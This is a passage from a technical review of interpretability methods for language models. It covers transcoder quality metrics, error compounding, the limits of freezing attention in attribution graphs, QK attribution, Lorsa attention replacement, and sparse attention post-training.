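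Next-token agreement also ignores the rest of the probability distribution. If the original model's top prediction after "1737 to 17" is 40 and the replacement's is 45, the test counts this as a failure, although both predictions give a later year. A replacement may also keep the same top prediction while giving far more probability to impossible years. The KL divergence detects such differences because it compares the two models' complete probability distributions.

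Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the MLP layers' outputs the transcoders reproduce. It gives more weight to directions in which the outputs vary a lot, whether or not later layers use them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that this can reverse the ranking of two methods. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small selection of the model's own neurons, with a trained linear correction, left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did but matched the original model's predictions more closely.

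Ameisen and colleagues compute two further measures from the attribution graph, after making all the edges positive and rescaling them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output.

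If error nodes supply 20 percent of the input at every step, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length, but the replacement score falls from 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 for paths of three steps to 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 for paths of seven. Longer paths in the per-layer graph may therefore explain most of the contrast with the cross-layer graph described earlier. The cross-layer graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the per-layer graph had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. Two steps at 0.80 would give a replacement score of 0.64, and four steps at 0.78 would give 0.37.

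Both scores measure the local replacement model, in which error nodes correct the output of every layer, so they do not show how well the transcoders would do on their own. A graph can also have a high score without being readable. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the full MLP layers, with all their neurons, would have a replacement score of 1.0.

Draye and colleagues report explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8, a replacement score of 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for their open cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained for low reconstruction error because training directly for the replacement score was unstable and noisy. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures come from different models and texts, so they don't show whether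 the methods have improved.

Per-layer transcoders are also hard to compare. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined open transcoders for Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 and found L0 values from 19 to 154. At a similar L0, the Gemma transcoders distorted their model's predictions more than the Qwen or Llama transcoders did. The researchers attribute this to an extra normalisation that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer.

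A transcoder can match a model's outputs better without capturing its mechanism more faithfully. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but the largest seemed to respond slightly less faithfully to perturbations.

### How errors compound across layers

Transcoders that are each accurate at their own layer can still make a poor replacement together. Let x be the input of an MLP layer in the original model and x̂ the input at the same place in the replacement. The difference between what the two models add to the residual stream there has two parts:

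    TC(x̂) − MLP(x) = [TC(x) − MLP(x)] + [TC(x̂) − TC(x)]

The first bracket is the transcoder's error on a clean input, which its training reduces. The second is its response to the errors of earlier layers, which ordinary training never measures. Both enter the residual stream and distort the next layer's input. Attention heads can increase the distortion, because they compute their patterns from the distorted residual stream and may attend to different tokens.

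As a rough model, suppose each layer multiplies the existing error by a factor g and adds a new error of size 1. After 12 layers, the total error is at most 12 if g is 1, about 40 if g is 1.2, and less than 5 if g is 0.8. These are upper limits because errors in different directions partly cancel. Still, the same accuracy at each layer can give a usable replacement in one model but not in another.

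The effect can be large. The citation feature of GPT-2 small lost more than half its activation when transcoders replaced the earlier MLP layers. The greater-than ablation largely avoids this problem because it replaces only MLP 10, which takes its input from unchanged layers and has only one layer after it. A test of the whole circuit, from the layer-0 features onwards, would have to deal with the problem.

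*DifFRACT* (2026) tests transcoders in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that produces an image in four passes. The normalised errors of the individual transcoders were between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image layers and much smaller for the text layers. Since such errors can compound over layers and passes, *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLP layers with transcoders, without error correction, and generated images for 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same as the original model's, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The similar images show that the errors did not ruin the output, but they are not enough to support that conclusion, because the features could still be carrying out different steps from the model's.

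One possible remedy is to train the transcoders end to end, so that training also accounts for their effect on the model's final output. But they can then learn to cancel one another's errors, and may do worse when run in a different combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this sort of mismatch between training and use matters. It presents a method that splits a model's weights into simple parts instead of imitating its layers, and tests it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method held up better than end-to-end trained transcoders when the evaluation procedure differed from the one used in training.

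### How much of a circuit sits in error nodes

Error nodes keep these errors from compounding in the local replacement model, but the influence that starts at them is unexplained. This unexplained share is a fifth of the influence on the output even at the replacement score of 0.8 that Draye and colleagues report, and 63 percent in the per-layer graph with a score of 0.37.

Pruning a graph for display leaves out more. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, their loosest setting kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87, the default kept 55 and gave 0.70, and the strictest kept 27 and gave 0.58. The simplified diagrams in their paper show only selected parts of such graphs. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because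 the diagrams often omit necessary but unremarkable parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

An intervention in the original model can confirm a path through several features even when error nodes supply half of the graph's influence. But a graph with large error nodes is poor evidence that a path does not exist, since the path may run through them. It also cannot support the claim that the features it shows are the whole circuit.

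Even the complete transcoder falls short of MLP 10 on the greater-than task, so its error matters for the task. The part of MLP 10's output that the transcoder misses may contain more features for ranges of years or come from some other mechanism. One could investigate this by holding the transcoder's features at their values for the 1737 prompt and adding the error vector from the 1762 prompt. If the model's predictions then shifted towards years after 1762, the error would contain information about the starting year that the circuit does not account for.

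## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen

An error node shows where an attribution graph is incomplete, but nothing in the graph marks what is lost when attention patterns are frozen. A graph with no error nodes could therefore still be missing the step that decided the answer.

### Why the method freezes attention

Since a transcoder replaces only the MLP layer, information still passes between tokens through the model's own attention heads. A head's score for a token is the product of a query, which depends on the residual stream at the reading token, and a key, which depends on the residual stream at the token it might read from. The softmax turns these scores into the head's weights:

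    A(t,s) = exp(score(t,s)) / Σ_r exp(score(t,r))

A component in an early layer can affect a later feature both by changing an attention head's scores and by changing what the head copies. Dunefsky and colleagues note that the combined effect can be very nonlinear. Holding the attention weights at their recorded values removes the effect on the scores and makes each head a fixed linear map from one token to another.

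Suppose a head divides its attention between two earlier tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. With a weight of 1, the first token's value would add 3 to the input of a target feature, and the second's would add nothing. The head therefore contributes 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, which the graph shows as an edge from the first token to the target.

Now suppose the first score is 2 only because a certain feature is active at the reading token, and would otherwise be 0. Without that feature, both weights would be 0.5 and the head would contribute 1.50. The feature is responsible for 1.14 of the 2.64, but its edge to the target through this head is zero.

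Dividing the 2.64 between the two sources can't correct this, because the sources are multiplied together and their separate effects don't add up to the total. Removing what the first token supplies would lower the target by 2.64, and removing the feature at the reading token would lower it by 1.14. These add up to 3.78, which is more than the head contributed.

A gradient doesn't solve the problem either. At the recorded scores, the target's input grows by 0.88 × 0.12 × 3 ≈ 0.31 per unit of the first score. For a difference of two units, this predicts a change of 0.63, but the actual change is 1.14. The edges are exact when attention is frozen. However, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on open-source software for drawing these graphs, that the resulting circuits often miss features that matter for attention.

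Tokens also compete for a head's attention. If something raised the second token's score from 0 to 2, the two weights would be equal and the first token's contribution would drop to 1.50, even though nothing at the first token had changed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

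Freezing attention patterns also keeps the analysis manageable. In the replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token, so explaining a single attention score would require considering about 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of features. A prompt has one such score for every head and every pair of tokens.

Each edge adds up all the routes between two features, so the graph doesn't show which attention heads carried the information. Two prompts could have similar edges between similar features even if different heads carried the information in each.

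### The missing word in an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole. Other features, which are active inside an acronym or inside one that starts with N, also promote the answer.

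The word "National" has almost no influence on the output in this graph. The researchers hypothesize that it contributes mainly by influencing attention patterns. This is plausible because the prompt already contains the N, so the model needs the initials of the words after "National", and a match between "N" and "National" could help direct its attention heads to those words.

But the graph is equally compatible with an explanation in which the model hardly uses "National". The heads might attend to any capitalised word that comes before a bracket and whose initial is still missing.

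The interventions in the paper don't show which of these explanations is correct. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a word, the features for its initial became weaker, and the feature group for "DA" responded to both "Digital" and "Analytics". These results support the three paths. But the researchers held the attention patterns fixed throughout, so an intervention on "National" could not have changed where any head attended. Testing the hypothesis would require suppressing the "National" features, letting the model recompute its attention patterns, and checking whether the heads at the end of the prompt still attend to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

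### Prompts on which attention does the work

The graph for the acronym explains most of the answer but doesn't account for one word. Ameisen and colleagues also describe two prompts for which their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku leave out the most important part of the computation.

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the earlier token to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. It shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the word occurred earlier in the text, but it doesn't explain why the model picked "Sally" over other earlier words, such as "visiting" or "sad". Unlike those words, "Sally" followed "Aunt", which is also the last word of the prompt.

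Earlier researchers had already explained this kind of copying, known as induction, in two-layer attention-only models. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as a step backward in this case.

Induction is simple enough that a reader can guess the missing step. The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to a feature that fires on the tokens after "(b)", and to the letter B itself. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. If a model always attended to the second option, whatever the question, its graph could look much the same.

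By investigating further by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to fire on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They conjectured that the letter B is first copied to the tokens of its answer, and that heads at the end of the prompt then attend to whichever answer carries the "correct answer" features. An alternative is that the model marks "B" and "1945" as belonging together and uses this mark to attend directly to the letter. The frozen graph fits both accounts, because both end with a head copying "B" to the last token. (Kamath and colleagues later used a method that does trace attention patterns to study both this prompt and the one about Aunt Sally.)

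It is hard to say how common such prompts are. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which the missing attention circuits made their graphs essentially useless, and they chose their published case studies from prompts where attention was not central. The success of these case studies therefore does not show how often the method would work on a randomly chosen prompt.

Researchers have kept the restriction when studying other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention in models that process images as well as text. The resulting graph may trace an answer back to part of an image, but it can't show why the model attended to that part. *DifFRACT* leaves its image generator's attention patterns unexplained to keep the analysis tractable, as the earlier work did.

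### Claims that survive and claims that do not

The Aunt Sally graph supports the claim that attention heads moved information about "Sally" from the earlier token to the last one, where it raised the probability of "Sally". Freezing does not weaken this claim, because the heads did give that token those weights in the recorded run. Any doubt about the edge comes from the transcoders. The same holds for the letter B. For the prompt it was built from, a graph can show what information the heads moved, where it came from and what it contributed.

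The graph can't show why the heads moved this information, so it can't be used to predict what they would do on another prompt. If we swapped the options so that 1945 became answer A, a model that recognises the correct year should answer "A", while one that always prefers the second option should still answer "B". The original graph does not favour either prediction. In a 2025 review of circuit research by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of a single prompt rather than general algorithms.

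A feature can also matter without having any edges. If its only role is to direct attention, its influence in the graph is zero, and pruning removes it. A reader of the pruned graph would not know that the feature had been active.

The usual quality scores, replacement and completeness, do not detect this because they both measure how much influence comes from error nodes, and a frozen attention pattern is not an error node. In the worked example, if the head supplies all of the target's input and the transcoders make no errors, both scores could be a perfect 1.0 even though the graph omits a feature responsible for 43 percent (1.14 / 2.64) of that input.

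Claims that two paths are independent need the same caution. In the Michael Jordan example, the interventions that seemed to confirm two parallel paths kept attention patterns fixed, so neither group of features could influence the other by changing where a head attends. The results therefore support independence only for effects that don't depend on changes in attention patterns.

### Interventions with fixed and with free attention

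When researchers intervene on the original model, they can either impose the recorded attention patterns or let the model compute new ones. The table shows how much this choice can matter for the head from the worked example. Before the intervention, the attention weights in every row are 0.88 and 0.12, and the target receives 2.64.

| Feature removed | Edge in the graph | Change in the target's input, attention fixed | Change in the target's input, attention free |
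|---|---|---|---|
| At the first token; supplies the whole value of 3 and does not affect the scores | 2.64 | −2.64 | −2.64 |
| At the reading token; raises the first score from 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.14 |
| At the first token; supplies 0.2 of the value of 3 but lowers the first score from 4 to 2 | 0.18 | −0.18 | +0.11 |

With fixed attention, the results match the edges in every row, as they must for direct edges. Such an experiment can still test the later steps of a path, but it can't reveal a feature's influence on attention, because attention is held fixed. The last row is the most misleading case, because the feature supports the target in both the graph and the fixed-attention experiment but suppresses it when the model runs freely.

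Freezing attention patterns also limits some of the evidence that transcoders are faithful. Ameisen and colleagues compared how their local replacement model and the original model responded to the same perturbations, but they froze the attention patterns in both. The comparison shows how well the transcoders imitate the MLP layers' response to a change. The agreement might have been lower if the original model's attention had been free to change.

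*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which traces circuits for memory tasks, also freezes attention during its interventions to isolate the MLP pathway. That is a reasonable aim, but using a stored memory presumably depends a good deal on which tokens the model attends to, and these interventions can't test that dependence.

Leaving attention free comes closer to showing what the model would do if a feature were missing, which is what most people want to know. But the results are harder to interpret, because other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues found signs of this on the Aunt Sally prompt. In a set of heads that carried information from "Sally" to the last token, they changed the strength of the features for names of aunts and uncles, but only where those heads computed their attention scores. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to stop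 it from repeating "Sally", but in fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering.

Their explanation, not yet explored in detail, is that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. If so, an experiment that lets attention patterns change can make an important head look dispensable. Running the experiment with both free and fixed attention is more informative than running either version alone. An effect that appears only with free attention must depend on changes in the attention patterns. An effect that is much larger with fixed attention suggests that the model would normally compensate by attending elsewhere.

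### Where half of the problem is enough

Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing as a standard way to divide the problem in two. Researchers first explain what the model does given its attention patterns, then explain the patterns. Dunefsky and colleagues argue similarly and consider the OV circuit extremely informative by itself. The division also lets researchers add the second explanation later without redoing the first. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs, now offers some for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that also trace attention.

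A graph with frozen attention patterns is enough when it is obvious which tokens the model needs and the computation of interest happens after their information has arrived, as in addition. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku separates a path that computes the last digit of the sum from others that estimate its size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the estimate of the size. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the expected 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. It is fairly clear why the model attends to the two numbers, so a reader can follow the arithmetic without an explanation of the attention.

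Graphs with frozen attention patterns can also be suitable for studying two-step factual recall. Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active first, followed by features that promote "Austin", alongside shortcuts that lead directly from Dallas to Austin. A frozen graph can provide evidence on whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. Studying how the word "capital" affects what the heads attend to would require a separate investigation.

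The company Goodfire used cross-layer transcoders to study the greater-than task in GPT-2 on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Lindsey and colleagues report that one feature fired only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and that it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another promoted even numbers after an odd starting year, which doesn't help with the task. These features show what the model does with the starting year, and the attention heads have no other year to choose because the prompt contains only one complete year.

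That would change with a prompt such as "After the war of 1650, the next war lasted from 1711 to 17". The model would still have to continue with a number greater than 11, and the same features might still do the comparison, but it would first have to attend to 1711 rather than 1650. A graph with frozen attention could show that the model used the right year, but not how it chose that year.

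## Tracing why an attention head attends where it does

In induction, the kind of copying that completes the Aunt Sally prompt, nearly all the computation goes into choosing where to attend. The standard explanation, from small attention-only models, involves two heads in different layers. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends to the word before and copies "Aunt" into the residual stream. When "Aunt" occurs again, an induction head in a later layer attends to "Sally", because it follows the earlier "Aunt", and copies it to the output.

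A graph with frozen attention patterns shows only the final step, in which the induction head copies a token. It leaves out the previous-token head's contribution, which affects the answer only by raising the induction head's attention score. To recover the missing part of the circuit, researchers have analysed the attention scores, replaced the attention layers with simpler parts, or retrained the model so that it attends to fewer tokens.

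### The score as a sum over feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues analyse the scores with a method they call QK attribution. It starts from the product of the query at the reading token t and the key at token s, here without its constant scale factor:

    score(t,s) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s,   with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Each of the two states can be written as a sum of active features, a constant bias b and an error ε that the features miss:

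    x_t = Σ_i a_i v_i + b + ε_t
    x_s = Σ_j a_j v_j + b + ε_s

Here a_i is the activation of feature i and v_i its direction in the residual stream. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

    score(t,s) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms that contain a bias or an error

The last step is to sort the terms by size and read the labels of the largest ones. Suppose an "Aunt" feature at the reading token has activation 2.0, a "previous token was Aunt" feature at "Sally" has activation 1.5, and the bracket for this pair equals 0.7. The pair then contributes 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 2.1. If the total score is 3.0, this pair, which is the match the standard explanation predicts, accounts for most of it.

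The expansion is exact, and Ge and colleagues had already used it in 2024. But a model has many heads, and most of their scores are irrelevant to the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also work out which heads carried each edge of the graph.

### Which heads carried an edge

An edge between two transcoder features sums over all the routes between them, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of attention layers in between. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. If five attention layers separate two features, information can pass through one of 12 heads or none at each layer, which gives 13⁵ ≈ 370,000 routes. The number is higher still if routes through different intermediate tokens are counted separately.

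Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one attention layer. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers. The part of such an edge that passes through attention is a simple sum over heads:

    Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV(h) v_s) · A_h(t,s)

In this formula, a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and each head's term is its head loading for the edge. Suppose the activations are 2.0 and 1.5. A head with an attention weight of 0.8 and a bracket of 0.5 has a loading of 1.2, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.2 has a loading of 0.3. A third head may attend to the source token with a weight of 0.9 and still have a loading of zero, if it copies nothing that the target feature reads. Ranking the heads by attention weight alone would put this one first.

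Using autoencoders instead of transcoders makes the edges through MLP layers nonlinear, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues also tried adding autoencoder features on the output of each attention layer to a transcoder graph and, separately, using multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic researchers had introduced in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each feature of a multitoken transcoder moves information with its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. Both alternatives accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

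### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds "Sally"

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the final "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggest that they combine two criteria, attending to any name and to the names of aunts and uncles. This is broader than the standard explanation, in which heads attend to whatever followed the same token earlier.

The intervention that stopped the model from repeating "Sally" supports this, since it weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features only where these heads compute their attention scores. It did not change what the heads would copy from "Sally", but the model now predicted generic names for aunts. Since the model still predicted aunts' names, the intervention seems to have removed mainly the information about where to find the right one.

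The earlier half of the circuit also appears. Nearly all the strong edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" pass through one set of heads and connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. At "Sally", query-side features for first names match key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

However, this match can't fully explain why "Sally" attends to the word directly before it. In "Uncle Bob and Aunt Sally", both "Uncle" and "Aunt" are titles, so the choice between them presumably depends on position. Kamath and colleagues leave position for future work. In models with rotary position embeddings, a common design, position affects how attention scores are computed from the residual stream but need not appear in the residual stream itself, in which case no list of residual-stream features would include it.

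One matching pair of features is often too simple an explanation, as a variant of the prompt shows. When the aunt is named Mary Sue and the prompt ends after the second "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side match "token after Mary" features on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on both sides match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak.

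This pattern rules out a head that compares a single property. Suppose the two matching terms are 2.0 and 1.5. If the head compared its inputs along one direction on each side, every term would be a query number times a key number. The product of the two cross terms would then equal the product of the matching terms, 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0, so the cross terms could not both be near zero. The heads must therefore check at least two properties separately. Kamath and colleagues also found several other interactions. One, between the query-side bias and name features, suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the reading token is.

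### Opposites, right answers and yellow bananas

Kamath and colleagues also used QK attribution on cases their earlier graphs had left unresolved. Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (big). The old graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't show how the meaning was reversed. The new analysis traced these edges to a limited set of heads. When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side of those heads, "grand" became much less likely and the model predicted "petit" and its synonyms instead. Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

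For the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads that carry the letter B attend to "correct answer" features. The query-side bias makes them do this to some extent in any context, and they do it more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of answer B and adding those features to the tokens of A or C, and consider the mechanism validated.

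This explains why the model attends to B once it has marked 1945 as the correct answer, but only partly explains how it marks 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question both contribute to that marking. Error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace this step further.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the color of bananas and compares it with the stated one, which is what they had expected it to do. The features on "banana" that fed the two answers varied somewhat, but not in a way that explained the difference. The heads did explain it, with "concordance heads" carrying the edge in the yellow case and "discordance heads" carrying it in the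 red case.

Together, the banana and yellow features raise the attention scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while banana and red features do the opposite. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query input of these heads on the yellow prompt, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The answer also flipped when they changed the output of a single head, if they made the change large enough.

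The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", features for numbers that differ by 5 interact with the feature for "5", and the concordance heads attend. If a 6 replaces the 5, the discordance heads attend. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. A graph that adds up all heads in each edge would have hidden this mechanism.

These heads are named for what they do on the prompts studied, and Kamath and colleagues generally expect them to have other roles elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) has since released HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads across many texts, and notes that heads are harder to visualise than neurons because a head combines two circuits and acts across a whole context.

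### Where a ranked list of pairs can mislead

QK attribution explains the score before the softmax, but a large score does not guarantee attention because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias adds roughly the same amount to every token's score, so it can be the largest term in the score for "Sally" and have almost no effect on whether the head attends there. Comparing each term with the corresponding terms at the other tokens would be safer. The data for this, including negative terms, are available, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding the tokens whose low scores matter.

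In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for low-dimensional signals, written by earlier components, that cause a head to attend where it does. They compare the head's attention score for one token with its average score for the others, because tokens compete for attention. This comparison is linear, so they can calculate how much each earlier component contributes to it.

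The number of pairs is another problem. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 terms, one per feature pair. The top ten add up to 3.0, and each of the others is 0.01 in size with a random sign. The others partly cancel, but their sum is typically about 0.01 × √9,990 ≈ 1.0 in size, a third of the top ten's total. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable subspaces, which gives a shorter description than a list of pairs. A head's score is high when query and key features align in one of these subspaces.

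An attention score also includes errors from both tokens. If features supplied 80 percent of what a head reads at each token, and all parts counted equally, pairs of features would account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the score. The rest would involve an error from at least one token. An edge in a transcoder graph has only one source, so the same error rate affects it less.

### Replacing attention with thousands of small heads

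The analysis so far uses the model's own heads, which may be as poor a unit of explanation as neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention has its own form of superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and a single job is spread over several heads. The paper introduces Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces an attention layer roughly as a transcoder replaces an MLP layer, with thousands of small heads in place of features.

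Each Lorsa head has an attention pattern A, reads one number from every token it attends to, and writes in one direction:

    z(t) = Σ_s A(t,s) · (w_v · x_s)
    output at t = z(t) · w_o

At each token, Lorsa keeps only the K heads with the largest z. For Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer, the researchers trained about 6,000 Lorsa heads per layer and kept 64 active. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 heads per layer, they trained about 32,000 and kept 128. The training loss is the squared error of the output, as for a transcoder, but without the sparsity penalty, because keeping only K heads already enforces sparsity.

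One of the Pythia units performs induction for a single word. It reads from features for "you" and "your" and raises the probability of "you". Its query side responds to the current token X, which can be "with", "thank" or "do", and its key side responds to a "you" that follows X. If "thank" appears again after "thank you", the unit would attend from the second "thank" back to "you". Two of the model's original heads in layer 5 contribute almost equally to this behavior, so examining only one would show about half of it. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of the units they found are spread over several original heads.

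A unit is also easier to interpret because everything it writes lies in one direction. He et al. compared automatic explanations of Lorsa heads with those of autoencoder features in 24 tests across the layers of Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. However, most of the Lorsa heads were inactive, as were most of the autoencoder features for attention outputs.

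Lorsa's weak point is the part that decides where to attend. Ideally, each Lorsa head would compare one property at the reading token with one property at the read token. When the researchers reduced the dimension of this comparison, the replacement became much less accurate. They suggest that a unit such as an induction head may need several dimensions because it has to match many different previous tokens. On the Mary Sue prompt, heads checked two properties at once, which also suggests that one dimension may not be enough.

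The researchers therefore kept the original dimension and saved parameters by having groups of 64 heads in Pythia, and 128 in Llama, share query and key weights, so all heads in a group attend to the same tokens. The heads in some groups have related functions, but the researchers saw no clear connection in others. An explanation of why one head attends to a token thus applies to its whole group, including heads that have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied.

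Lorsa also computes its own attention patterns, and it is trained only to match the original attention layer's outputs. Suppose "Sally" occurs twice and both tokens carry nearly the same information. The original head may attend to the first and the Lorsa head to the second, and their outputs will hardly differ. The features that direct the Lorsa head might then be different from those that direct the original. The researchers report that Lorsa's query and key weights aren't simply copies of the original ones. That makes sense if Lorsa separates functions that the original heads mix, but it also means one can't assume that the same features direct attention in both.

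Induction requires two attention layers to work together, but in their early attempts He, Wang and colleagues found no Lorsa heads whose queries or keys depended on earlier Lorsa heads. The later version of their paper (2026) reports "clean global circuits" in a fully sparsified toy transformer. It also describes heads that perform induction on parts of tokens, at the level of characters. A toy model is a reasonable place to begin because researchers can check an induction circuit there against a mechanism they already understand. The result doesn't settle whether circuits through Lorsa heads remain as readable in a large model.

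### Graphs with both layers replaced

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders to build what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page gives April 2026 as the release date. The graphs include both attention units and transcoder features as nodes. A path can run from a feature at one token through a particular Lorsa head to a feature at another, so the reader can see which unit carried the edge.

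For each Lorsa node, the site also lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention, along with the features that contribute most individually. The list of individual features helps when a feature's contribution is spread across many pairs. If an "Aunt" feature adds 0.1 to the score through each of 20 key features, no single pair stands out, but the feature contributes 2.0 in total.

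Neuronpedia presents the Dallas–Austin prompt as an example of the new graphs. This graph could show whether features for "capital" influence which tokens the Lorsa heads attend to, which the earlier graph for Gemma 2 2B did not show. The answer would apply to Qwen3-1.7B's replacement model, and an intervention would be needed to establish that it also holds for Qwen3-1.7B itself.

Replacing both kinds of layer can also introduce errors in both. He et al. found that Lorsa's errors tend to occur on the same tokens as those of autoencoders trained on the same attention layers, and to point in similar directions. Some of what attention computes may therefore be hard for any sparse method to capture, and a second sparse replacement is unlikely to reveal what the first missed.

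### Training the model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of the method. They continue training an existing language model with a gate on every attention weight:

    new weight(t,s) = gate(t,s) × A(t,s)

The gate is 1 with a probability that depends on the query and the key, and otherwise 0. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The pressure to close gates grows while the loss is below the target and eases when the loss rises above it. Softmax weights can be small but never exactly zero, and they always sum to one, whereas a head with gates can close all of them and read nothing.

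They set the target loss for GPT-2 at 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they set it at 2.29, compared with 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. On average, GPT-2 then used 0.22 percent of its possible attention connections and OLMo used 0.44 percent. For GPT-2, which they trained on texts of 64 tokens, this comes to fewer than ten pairs of tokens per head.

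The researchers tested induction with a string of letters that the model has to repeat. To account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right letter, they needed 61 of the 144 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. These nine also show the typical induction pattern more clearly, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. The figure of 61 may be larger than necessary, because the researchers ranked the heads by the effect of changing each one separately, which underestimates the importance of heads that can replace one another.

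To study edges between features, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. For each edge, they removed one attention component at a time and recorded how much of the edge disappeared. This avoids listing every route, although a route through two heads counts towards both. Across ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90 percent of an edge took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Computing the scores for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates contribute exactly zero.

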